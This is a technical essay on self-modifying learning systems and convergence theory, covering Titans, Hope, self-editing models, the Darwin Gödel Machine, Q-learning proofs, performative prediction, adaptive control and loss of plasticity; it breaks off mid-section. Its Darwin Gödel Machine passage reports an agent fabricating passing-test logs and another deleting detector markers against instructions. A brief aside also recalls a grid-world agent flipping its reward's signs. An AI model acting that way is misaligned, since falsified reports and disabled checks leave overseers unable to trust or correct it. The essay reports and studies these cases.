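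Behrouz and his co-authors justify momentum by analogy with human memory, in which a surprising moment keeps our attention on what follows. The formula works slightly differently, because the carried-over part repeats the earlier correction and so strengthens the surprising item itself rather than the items after it.

The memory's weights change with every token, or after every small batch of tokens to save time. What they store is lost when the text ends. Training fixes everything else in advance: the matrices that produce keys and values, the rules that set θ, η and α, the memory's starting weights, and a separate set of numbers that store general knowledge of the task.

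The best Titans versions with 760 million weights averaged 52.5 per cent on eight language tests, compared with 48.6 for a transformer of the same size and 51.4 for the best earlier hybrid. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits, fell from 25.2 for the transformer to 18.6 for Titans, a drop in average surprise from 4.66 to 4.22 bits. In another test, models had to find a number hidden in a text of about 16,000 tokens. The best Titans version for long texts found it 97 per cent of the time, while three earlier fixed-memory models managed at most 5 per cent. That comparison left out ordinary transformers, but in a later test by largely the same group, a transformer found the number 94 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed one component of Titans at a time, forgetting mattered most, followed by momentum.

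Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own small version because the original team had released no code and had left several design choices unclear. Adding the memory raised a ranking score on film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established method scored 0.45. They attribute the lower score to cutting each input into short chunks, which they did because their hardware was limited. They also froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. This doesn't contradict the hidden-number test, which measures whether a memory can hold something until the end of a text. But it counts against the idea that such a memory, on its own, lets a finished model keep improving.

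### Ordinary weights after release

Most developers freeze a model's ordinary weights when they release it. They could keep training, but each new training step can damage what earlier steps stored, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues point out that a transformer has only two speeds, since its working memory changes with every token and its weights never do. They propose a chain of blocks with speeds in between. A block with period C collects gradients for C tokens and then applies them together:

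$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{\text{last } C \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta; x_t)$$

Each block updates on a fixed schedule, regardless of how surprising the text is. If one block updates every 16 tokens and another every 1,024, a misleading passage can overwrite the first block long before it affects the second. The slower block can then help restore what the faster one lost, because training connects their starting values. People fix the update periods, the loss L and the design of the learning rates.

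They tested this on versions of Llama 3, Meta's family of models, by having the model learn to translate from two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. In-context learning worked well with either language alone but lost most of its benefit when the model had to learn both in sequence. With three additional levels of memory, the model came close to the scores for a single language. In *Mela*, Chen (2026) also combines a fast and a slow memory, both based on the Titans update, and reports better language modelling than transformers at three model sizes.

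A model can also write some of its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of statements that follow from the passage. Standard training on this text then changes the model's weights. In the outer loop, the researchers try several self-edits for each passage. After each one, they test the model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. They then train the model to write more self-edits like those that led to better answers.

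After training on the passage itself, the model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly. Training on data it had written itself raised this to 39.7 per cent before the outer loop had run and to 47.0 per cent after two rounds of it. Data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent. On a simplified set of visual puzzles, where the model also chose training settings such as the learning rate, the outer loop raised the success rate from 20 to 72.5 per cent. This final test contained only eight puzzles.

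Each trial of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required a training run and a test. Accuracy on earlier passages also fell as the model applied more edits, so the method didn't prevent forgetting.

The changes to the weights last until later training overwrites them, which makes this a deeper form of self-change than in Titans. But the model supplies only data and settings to a fixed update procedure that it cannot access. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that used a different model, Qwen3-8B, has the same limit, although it notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program. People also choose the test questions, so the model learns to write edits that raise its score on those questions.

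### Memories that set their own targets

Titans changes its memory but not the way that memory learns. In a 1993 paper on a "self-referential" weight matrix, Schmidhuber proposed removing this division. His network had extra outputs that could select and change any of the network's own weights, including the weights that controlled those outputs.

Kazuki Irie and colleagues turned the idea into a practical layer in 2022, in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. Leaving out some normalisation, the layer computes

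$$(y_t, k_t, q_t, \beta_t) = W_{t-1}x_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}q_t - W_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

One matrix W maps each input to the layer's output y, a key k, a query q and a number β. The function σ turns β into a step size between 0 and 1. The update moves the matrix's response to the key, Wk, towards its response to the query, Wq, so W determines both the target and the step size of its own update. After the update, the same input would produce a different key, target and step size.

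Hope, the language model in *Nested Learning*, applies this principle to the Titans memory. It has separate memories for content, keys, values, step size η and retention α. (In Hope, α is the share that the memory keeps, whereas in Titans it is the share that it erases.) Every memory, written M_□, passes the current value v through itself to get its own target:

$$\hat v_{\square,t} = M_{\square,t-1}(v_t), \qquad M_{\square,t} = M_{\square,t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) - \eta_t \nabla L\big(M_{\square,t-1};\, k_t, \hat v_{\square,t}\big)$$

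The loss L is again the squared distance between the memory's response to the key and the target. The subtracted term with kkᵀ weakens what the memory already stores under that key. Hope then passes the output through the chain of blocks with different speeds. To make training fast enough, Hope keeps the key, target and step-size memories constant within each short chunk of text, so it learns by a fixed rule until the chunk ends and the rule changes.

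With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the results were:

| Model | Average on eight language tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.4 | 17.9 |
| Titans | 56.8 | 15.6 |
| Hope | 58.0 | 14.4 |

In a separate comparison, freezing the map that produces the values lowered average accuracy from 58.1 to 55.1 per cent, the largest drop from any single change. Hope got a perfect score on a set of artificial languages that require a model to track a changing state, such as whether a count is odd or even. Irie and colleagues' layer did too, but it can't be trained in parallel. Transformers remained better at exact recall. On one test of extracting facts from documents, a transformer scored 67.3 per cent and Hope scored 41.9.

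Three of the four *Nested Learning* authors had developed Titans, and the comparisons are their own. The closest outside test comes from Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, who built a version for images with simpler memories, each a single matrix. It isn't a replication of the language results, but it shows how the self-referential update behaves in other hands. For such memories, the target cancels part of the formula, and the whole update becomes a multiplication:

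$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top} - \eta_t (k_t - v_t) k_t^{\top}\big)$$

A memory that starts at zero therefore stays at zero whatever the input, so the trained starting values are essential. Multiplication can also make a memory grow without limit. If every quantity is a single number, with k = 1, v = −1, α = 0.9 and η = 1, the bracket is 0.9 − 1 − 2 = −2.1. Each such step more than doubles the memory's size, and ten steps multiply it by more than 1,600. Because the memories also determine the next step size and target, an error in one can affect all later updates.

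Peng and colleagues prevented this with a fixed limit on the step size. In the example, the limit reduces η from 1 to about 0.05 and the bracket becomes 0.75. They prove that with their limits no memory can grow in size from one token to the next, so the guarantee comes from a part that the network can't change. Without the main limit, training broke down early. In a small version of the model, letting the keys, values, step size and retention adapt within each image raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 81.7 to 82.3 per cent.

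Hope and its image version can adjust their keys, targets and step sizes, but only within a formula that people wrote. In both, the map that produces queries is also fixed, and the memories' starting values are fixed once training ends.

### An agent that edits its own code

A system with access to its own program can change its code as well as the numbers in a formula. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead.

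The system starts with an archive that contains one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code.
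4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten simple checks and moving on to more tasks if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing their own solutions. The full system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits, and better than a version that kept only the latest agent. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars in language model fees.

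These gains come entirely from changes to the code around a language model whose weights stayed fixed. The SWE-bench scores are far below those of current systems because the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Zhang and colleagues chose this version of SWE-bench because its tasks were supposed to be solvable, but OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent of the 138 often-failed tasks it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. Selecting agents by such tests can favour a worse agent over a better one.

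Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent better at programming tasks will be better at improving agents, since both involve editing code. This may hold on average, but an edit can raise an agent's score while making its code harder to improve. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this problem by guiding the search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, without a separate evolutionary search beforehand.

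### The rule that accepts an edit

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because the acceptance rule only requires it to run and still be able to edit code. Its score affects how often it later becomes a parent. Zhang and colleagues chose this loose rule because a poor agent may contain a feature that becomes useful several generations later. People chose the acceptance rule, the method of selecting parents, the language model and the tests, and no agent could edit them.

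Some successors leave fewer parts fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Gödel Agent does this by replacing parts of its program while it runs. Such a system could discover a better way of improving itself, but a bad edit can also damage its ability to make or recognise good edits. If it could edit the scoring as well, the easiest improvement might be to award itself a higher score, as the grid-world agent did by changing the signs in its reward function.

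Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though the system could not edit its main tests. Sakana AI, one of the organisations involved, reported in 2025 that an agent had claimed to run tests on its code when it had not. It had written a false log of passing tests and later treated it as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such fabrications, and scored agents with a detector that looked for special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite an instruction to leave it alone, so the detector found no fabrications. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every edit. The detector's code had not changed, but its result depended on logging code that the agent could rewrite.

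## When learning settles, and when it should not

An agent that can edit the code behind its own test scores may end up almost anywhere, but most learning systems have a fixed update rule. For many of these systems, mathematicians can prove where the state is heading without knowing which data will arrive. They usually do this by showing that the update rule shrinks the state's distance from a goal.

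### Step sizes and noise

The simplest example is a program that estimates the mean of some noisy measurements. Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, write its update as

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\,(y_n - x_n)$$

where y_n is the newest measurement and a_n is the step size. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, x is the ordinary average of all the measurements so far. The coin predictor's steps follow the same sequence but start at 1/3.

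If the measurements are independent and have variance σ², the average of n of them has variance σ²/n, so the estimate converges. With a constant step a, it doesn't. Each update keeps a share 1 − a of the old error and adds a share a of the new noise, so the variance v settles where

$$v = (1-a)^2 v + a^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad v = \frac{a}{2-a}\,\sigma^2$$

For a = 0.1 this is 0.053σ², the same as for an average of 19 measurements. The estimate keeps fluctuating by that much however long the program runs.

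Steps can also shrink too quickly. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the updates multiply the initial error by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16. The product of these fractions approaches 1/2, so half of the initial error stays in the estimate permanently.

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published conditions that exclude both problems:

$$\sum_n a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty$$

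The first condition ensures that the steps can carry the estimate any distance, and the second limits the total noise they let in. Steps of 1/n satisfy both. Steps of 1/n² violate the first condition, and a constant step violates the second. Vajjha and his co-authors point out that in some situations steps that shrink more slowly still lead to convergence, and do so faster.

### A distance that shrinks on average

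The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found in the 1890s that one can prove a system stable without solving its equations, by finding a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling. In a noisy system this quantity will sometimes rise, so the proof must show that it falls on average.

For the estimate of a mean μ, a suitable Lyapunov function is the squared error, z_n = (x_n − μ)². Averaging over the next measurement gives

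$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1}\mid \text{past}] = (1-a_n)^2 z_n + a_n^2\sigma^2 \;\le\; (1-a_n)\,z_n + \sigma^2 a_n^2$$

The pull towards the goal is proportional to the step and the noise is proportional to the square of the step, so the pull outweighs the noise when steps are small. The squared error falls on average whenever it is above 0.053σ² at a step of 0.1, or above 0.005σ² at a step of 0.01.

Robbins and David Siegmund turned this idea into a general theorem in 1971. In one special case, z_n is never negative and satisfies

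$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1}\mid \text{past}] \;\le\; (1-T_n)\,z_n + C\,T_n^2$$

for some constant C and some steps T_n that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. Then z_n converges to zero with probability one. The estimate of the mean fits the theorem with T_n = a_n and C = σ². The same theorem covers far more complicated update rules, provided that someone can find a suitable distance.

### The proof for Q-learning

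Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proves that the estimates in Q-learning, which move towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state, converge to the optimal values with probability one, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate estimate for each pair.
- The rewards and the transition probabilities never change, and the discount γ is below 1.
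- The learner chooses its actions by a fixed policy, whatever its estimates are.
- Under that policy, the learner can get from any state–action pair to any other, and its visits don't follow a fixed cycle.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The proof starts from the discount factor, γ. Suppose every estimate in the table is within 10 of its true value. Then the best estimate in any state is also within 10 of the true best value, and discounting multiplies that error by γ. With γ = 0.9, the average target is within 9 of its true value.

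But the learner updates only one entry at a time, so entries that it rarely visits improve slowly. If it visits the rarest pair a fraction d of the time, the average update shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least

$$f = 1 - d\,(1-\gamma)$$

With 100 pairs, all visited equally often, f is 0.999. If the learner never visited one of the pairs, f would be 1 and the argument would rightly fail.

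The largest error is an awkward Lyapunov function because it changes abruptly when a different entry becomes the worst one. Zhang uses a smooth substitute, half the squared p-norm of the errors e_i:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i |e_i|^p\Big)^{2/p}$$

For large p this is close to half the square of the largest error. With N pairs, the average update lowers φ if f·N^{1/p} is below 1. For N = 100 and f = 0.999, p must exceed about 4,600. Nobody computes with such a p, since the proof only needs one to exist.

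The last difficulty is that consecutive samples depend on each other. A learner in one corner of a maze will probably be near that corner at the next step, so its errors don't cancel as those of independent measurements do. Zhang examines the estimates only at selected moments, separated by longer and longer stretches. Over a long stretch, the learner's position nearly stops depending on where it began. The combined update over each stretch is then the long-run average update, plus noise that averages zero, plus a remainder roughly the size of the square of the combined step size. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem allows for the noise and the remainder. Zhang then shows that the estimates can't stray far between the selected moments.

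### What the Lean verification certifies

Zhang wrote the whole proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. This version, from November 2025, was the first formal verification that Q-learning converges when its samples come from a single continuing run. Vajjha and his co-authors had earlier used another proof checker, Coq, to verify a general theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. That theorem applies readily to an older form of Q-learning, which counts the visits to each pair and gives each pair its own step size. Zhang notes that applying it to the form most programs use would also require a proof that the step sizes used at each pair add up to infinity.

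There was good reason to check, because published work on similar algorithms contains mistakes. Zhang's examples include a major result in a peer-reviewed paper, acknowledged as wrong in the paper's erratum, and a gap in the first edition of a standard textbook. But full rigour is laborious. One formula, for the average of a quantity after several random steps, is obvious to a human reader but took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

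The verification confirms that the conclusion follows from the listed assumptions. It doesn't cover SARSA, policy gradients, neural networks, or learners that change their exploration as their estimates improve, as most practical programs do. It gives no rate of convergence. The lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from the method of proof, and a proof on paper already covers ν = 1. The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, whereas computers use rounded ones.

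### How a weight can grow without limit

Some games have more positions than a computer can store, so a table with an entry for every pair is impossible. Larger systems instead calculate many estimates from a smaller set of weights. Zhang also verified a proof for the simplest such case, linear temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state. The proof requires the learner to visit states as often as the policy it is evaluating would.

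In the 1990s, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed with two states what can happen otherwise. A single weight w gives an estimate of w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the learner updates only on the step from the first state to the second, the prediction error is 2γw − w and the update is

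$$w \leftarrow w + a\,(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + a(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

With a step size a = 0.1 and a discount factor γ = 0.9, each update multiplies the weight by 1.08, so 100 updates raise it from 1 to about 2,200. Each update moves the first estimate towards its target, but moves the target 1.8 times as far. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of ingredients behind this the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them stops the growth in this example:

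- Shared weights. If each state had its own estimate, the second would stay where it was and the first would settle at γ times that value.
- Bootstrapping, which means that the target contains the learner's own estimates. If the target were the actual return, zero, each update would multiply w by 0.9.
- Off-policy data, in which states appear in different proportions than under the policy in question. Suppose the run ends after the second state and the learner also updates there. That update multiplies w by 1 − 4a = 0.6, and the two together multiply it by 0.65.

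Q-learning with a table has the second and third ingredients but not the first, so its convergence proof doesn't conflict with this example. DQN, the game-playing program, has all three and still learned many games well, so divergence is possible with the triad but not certain.

### Guarantees against any sequence

These proofs assume that the data come from a source with fixed probabilities. Another branch of learning theory drops that assumption and compares the learner with the single choice that would have worked best in hindsight. The difference between their total losses is called the learner's regret.

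The coin predictor has a strong guarantee of this kind. Suppose that N tosses, in any order, contain n heads. Multiplying the predictor's probabilities for each toss gives the whole sequence a probability of

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)\binom{N}{n}}$$

The best constant estimate, n/N, gives the sequence a probability of at most one divided by the same binomial coefficient. The predictor's total surprise therefore exceeds that of the best constant estimate by at most log₂(N + 1) bits. For 1,000 tosses that is less than 10 bits, or about 0.01 bits per toss, even if an opponent chose the sequence to make the predictor do badly. Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that gradient descent has a similar guarantee for bowl-shaped losses, where its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

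A predictor can have low regret without converging. If heads and tails come in alternating runs, each twice as long as the one before, the estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and the regret bound still holds. Low regret also doesn't guarantee good predictions. If the coin instead alternates on every flip, the best constant estimate does no better than guessing, so the coin predictor has little regret despite predicting poorly.

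The comparison also assumes a fixed sequence of tosses. If the tosses depended on the predictions, a different estimate would have led to different tosses, and we could not learn from the bound how well that estimate would have done.

### Predictions that change their own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study learners whose predictions affect the outcome. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest loss ℓ on the data that the current model produced:

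$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model.

In one of their examples, a feature X is either 1 or −1, a model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Retraining to minimise squared error replaces θ with μ + εθ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, θ moves from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.12 and 0.124, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125. At that value, when X is 1, the model predicts a 62.5 per cent chance of heads, which matches the true chance.

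The general theorem needs three numbers. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters, β the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and m the smallest curvature of the loss. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/m. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\beta}$$

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a failure for each assumption that one might drop. A traffic app illustrates what goes wrong when the data respond too sharply. If it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear, and if it predicts a clear road, everyone takes it. Retraining then alternates between the two predictions and never settles.

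A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. In the coin example, the average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.167. That model forecasts 66.7 per cent when the true chance is 63.3, and its error is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 for the stable model. Exaggerating the bias makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the false forecast adds. A learner that minimises its error over the data it causes therefore has an incentive to change that data, which Krueger and colleagues studied in recommenders. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the most accurate one are close together when ε is small and the curvature is large.

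*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the research that followed, describes extensions to several learners that retrain at once, and to generative models that train partly on their own output. The generative models converge if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves convergence even under strong feedback, provided that some part of the outcome, however small, doesn't depend on the model and that each update is suitably normalised or regularised. In the coin example, μ is that part. An engineer can also calculate the strength of the feedback and the stable value after only two rounds of retraining. The first two changes in θ are 0.1 and 0.02, so ε is 0.2 and the stable value is 0.125.

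### Controllers that learn while they act

Control engineers had dealt with learners that affect their own data decades earlier. An adaptive controller estimates the properties of a machine while it is steering that machine. Suppose that an aircraft's tilt x grows at an unknown rate θ unless the controller applies a correction u:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \theta x + u, \qquad u = -(\hat\theta + 1)\,x, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = x^2$$

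Here θ̂ is the controller's estimate of θ. If it is correct, the tilt decays to zero. A Lyapunov function for the whole system adds the squared tilt to the squared error of the estimate:

$$V = x^2 + (\theta - \hat\theta)^2, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -2x^2$$

V never rises, so neither error can grow without limit, and V can stop falling only if x goes to zero. But the formula does not force θ̂ towards θ. With θ = 2, a starting tilt of 1 and a starting estimate of 0, the tilt vanishes and the estimate stops at 1 + √2, about 2.41. A level aircraft provides no information about how fast it would tip over, so the estimate stays wrong. To get the right value, engineers must make the machine follow a command that varies enough, a condition called persistent excitation.

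The proof also assumes that the equation for the machine is complete. Suppose the correction passes through two components, each with a lag of a tenth of a second. A standard stability test shows that the system becomes unstable once θ̂ exceeds 11.8. In this controller θ̂ can never fall, because x² is never negative. If small disturbances keep the average of x² at 0.01, θ̂ rises by 0.01 per second, and the controller appears to work well until θ̂ passes the limit after about 16 minutes.

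In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that the adaptive algorithms of the time had this weakness. A regular oscillation in the command at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance of the output, could raise the controller's gain without limit. The high gain then set off fast motions that the model left out. The existing stability proofs were correct, but real machines did not meet their assumptions. The paper caused so much discussion that the journal added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

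By then an aircraft with an adaptive controller had crashed. One of the three X-15s, American rocket planes, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gains in flight. On 15 November 1967 that plane went out of control and broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Investigators at the time pointed to an electrical disturbance and to the pilot's misreading of an instrument. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the plane's abnormal behaviour in a detailed simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they examined how the interaction between the aircraft and the controller might have led to the instability. They also designed a controller with a Lyapunov proof that allows for the limited travel of the control surfaces. A simulation can show that the MH-96 could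 have contributed to the crash, but not how much it did.

One repair is to keep the estimate within fixed bounds. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a smooth version of this method restores robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. In the tilt example, a cap of 10 on θ̂ would keep the system below the unstable range.

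### Convergence from the agent's side

Convergence proofs usually refer to something outside the learner, such as the true mean or the optimal values. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel and colleagues propose two definitions of convergence that refer to the agent's own states.

One definition of convergence in behaviour uses the smallest number of states that would reproduce everything an agent might do from time t onwards. The agent's behaviour has converged when this number can't fall any further. Suppose a coin predictor stops updating after 20 tosses. Reproducing its estimates takes 231 states at the start, three when one toss remains, and one after the last toss.

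The number of states is a whole number that never rises, so it must eventually stop falling. Every bounded agent's behaviour therefore converges in this sense, even if the agent never stops changing its estimates. The useful information is how many states remain. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, an agent that settles on one way of choosing ends with a single state.

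Abel and colleagues' other definition is about performance. They compare how well the agent can expect to do on different occasions when it is in exactly the same internal state, and call the largest difference the distortion. Performance has converged when the distortion stops falling. If a coin predictor holds counts of (50, 50) on two occasions, but someone has replaced the fair coin with a bent one in between, its expected performance differs even though its state is the same, so the distortion is above zero.

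An agent with zero distortion may still have more to learn. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent has zero distortion, even at the start, if its state always includes the latest observation and that observation fully describes the situation. Its performance can still improve, but only when its internal state changes. They also show that either kind of convergence can come first.

Robbins and Monro's conditions require steps that shrink forever, but a bounded agent has a finite number of states and can't store infinitely many different step sizes. For example, if a program keeps the average of fair coin tosses as an ordinary 32-bit number, then after about 17 million tosses a single update is too small to survive rounding, and the estimate stays at whatever value it has reached. Abel and colleagues leave open whether anyone can design a bounded Q-learner that converges in the classical sense.

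### When the best agent never stops learning

Suppose measurements have a noise variance of 1, and their mean drifts at random with a variance of 0.01 per step. A constant step size of 0.1 keeps the average squared error at about 0.095, close to the best possible. The ordinary average gives old measurements as much weight as new ones, so its average squared error reaches about 3.3 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing, even though its step sizes satisfy Robbins and Monro's conditions.

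*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general definition. It starts with a set of simple agents, called a basis, and describes learning as switching between them. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves exactly like one member of the basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

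The researchers tested this in a small grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At each time step, the world had a one in 1,000 chance of switching to another version, and the agent could not see which version it was in. Averaged over 250 runs, Q-learning earned more reward with a constant step size of 0.1 than with one that shrank to zero, a conclusion the researchers call unsurprising.

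Under this definition, whether an agent stops learning depends on the basis. The coin predictor never stops if the basis consists of all constant estimates, but it stopped before the first toss if the basis includes the predictor itself. This is the sceptic's folding argument in another form. The researchers accept that the dependence is unavoidable, but reply that the choice of basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, because the available hardware and the design of the network determine which simple agents are possible. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will eventually stop learning.

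*Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) adds a requirement on plasticity, which measures how strongly observations influence actions. In their version, which includes the agent's attitude to risk, a continual learner's plasticity must be above zero infinitely often. A constant step size seems to guarantee this, but in a neural network it may not be enough for useful learning.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

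Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In their main experiment, each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. The network was trained on 1,200 images and tested on 200 new ones before moving on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

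On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they scored close to or below a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened with every step size the researchers tried, over 30 runs each. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, because the tests covered only the current task.

A second test added classes to an image-recognition problem, five at a time, until there were 100. At each stage, the network trained on all the classes available. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but the advantage disappeared after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than theirs.

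The loss can also occur when the task never changes. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a floor with constant friction. Its average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt. The robot's data kept changing because its behaviour did, even though its environment stayed the same. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, cites other researchers' finding that early training in reinforcement learning can harm later learning.

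Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the failing networks had become almost permanently inactive, others had become nearly copies of each other, and weights had grown large. Some popular techniques made the loss of plasticity worse, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Their own remedy is continual backpropagation. It adds one operation to ordinary training, which is to replace a few of the least useful units with fresh random ones. The algorithm tracks the usefulness of each unit as a running average:

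$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here h is the unit's output and the w_k are its outgoing weights. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it doesn't affect what the network computes. The algorithm doesn't replace a new unit until a set number of updates have passed. In the test with 100 classes, replacing about one unit in the 512-unit final layer every 200 updates was enough to remove the loss of plasticity entirely.

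Two simpler methods also helped. L2 regularisation pulls all weights towards zero, and Shrink and Perturb combines this with small random changes to every weight. L2 regularisation alone kept the object-recognition network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, but in the walking robot it made the weights so small that the robot could not commit to a good way of walking. These networks were far smaller than current language models, which Dohare and colleagues considered too expensive to study systematically, so the results can't show whether a large model would lose plasticity, or how quickly.

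Researchers have since proposed several explanations and remedies, many of which *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites. Some attribute the loss of plasticity to inactive units, and others to a loss of curvature, which leaves few directions in which changing the weights makes a difference. One remedy pulls weights towards their starting values instead of zero. Another adds a fresh set of weights to a network that has stopped improving, and a third limits how much an update changes the network's outputs for inputs outside the current batch.

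*Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) describes a method that estimates how useful each weight is, adds random noise to the gradient step, and scales down the combined step for useful weights. Useful weights barely change, while useless ones keep changing and stay available for new tasks. The estimates come from recent data, so a skill that those data never require can still fade.

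## Keeping a constraint while a fixed update rule runs

A network can lose a skill or a safety rule that its recent training data never require. Convergence proofs rarely rule this out, because most of them describe only where learning ends up, while a constraint has to hold after every update. For some systems mathematicians can prove that it will, and every exact guarantee of this kind depends on the same short argument.

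### The induction behind exact guarantees

Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the constraint. The argument needs two facts:

$$C(s_0), \qquad C(s) \Rightarrow C\big(u(s,a,o)\big)\ \text{ for every } s,\, a,\, o$$

Because the constraint holds at the start and the update rule never breaks it, it holds after every update. A condition that the update rule never breaks is called an invariant. The proof covers every observation that could arrive, so nobody has to predict the data.

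Suppose a designer wants a weight w to stay between −1 and 1. After each ordinary training step αg, the program moves the weight to the nearest point of that interval, an operation called projection:

$$w \leftarrow \min\{1,\ \max\{-1,\ w + \alpha g\}\}$$

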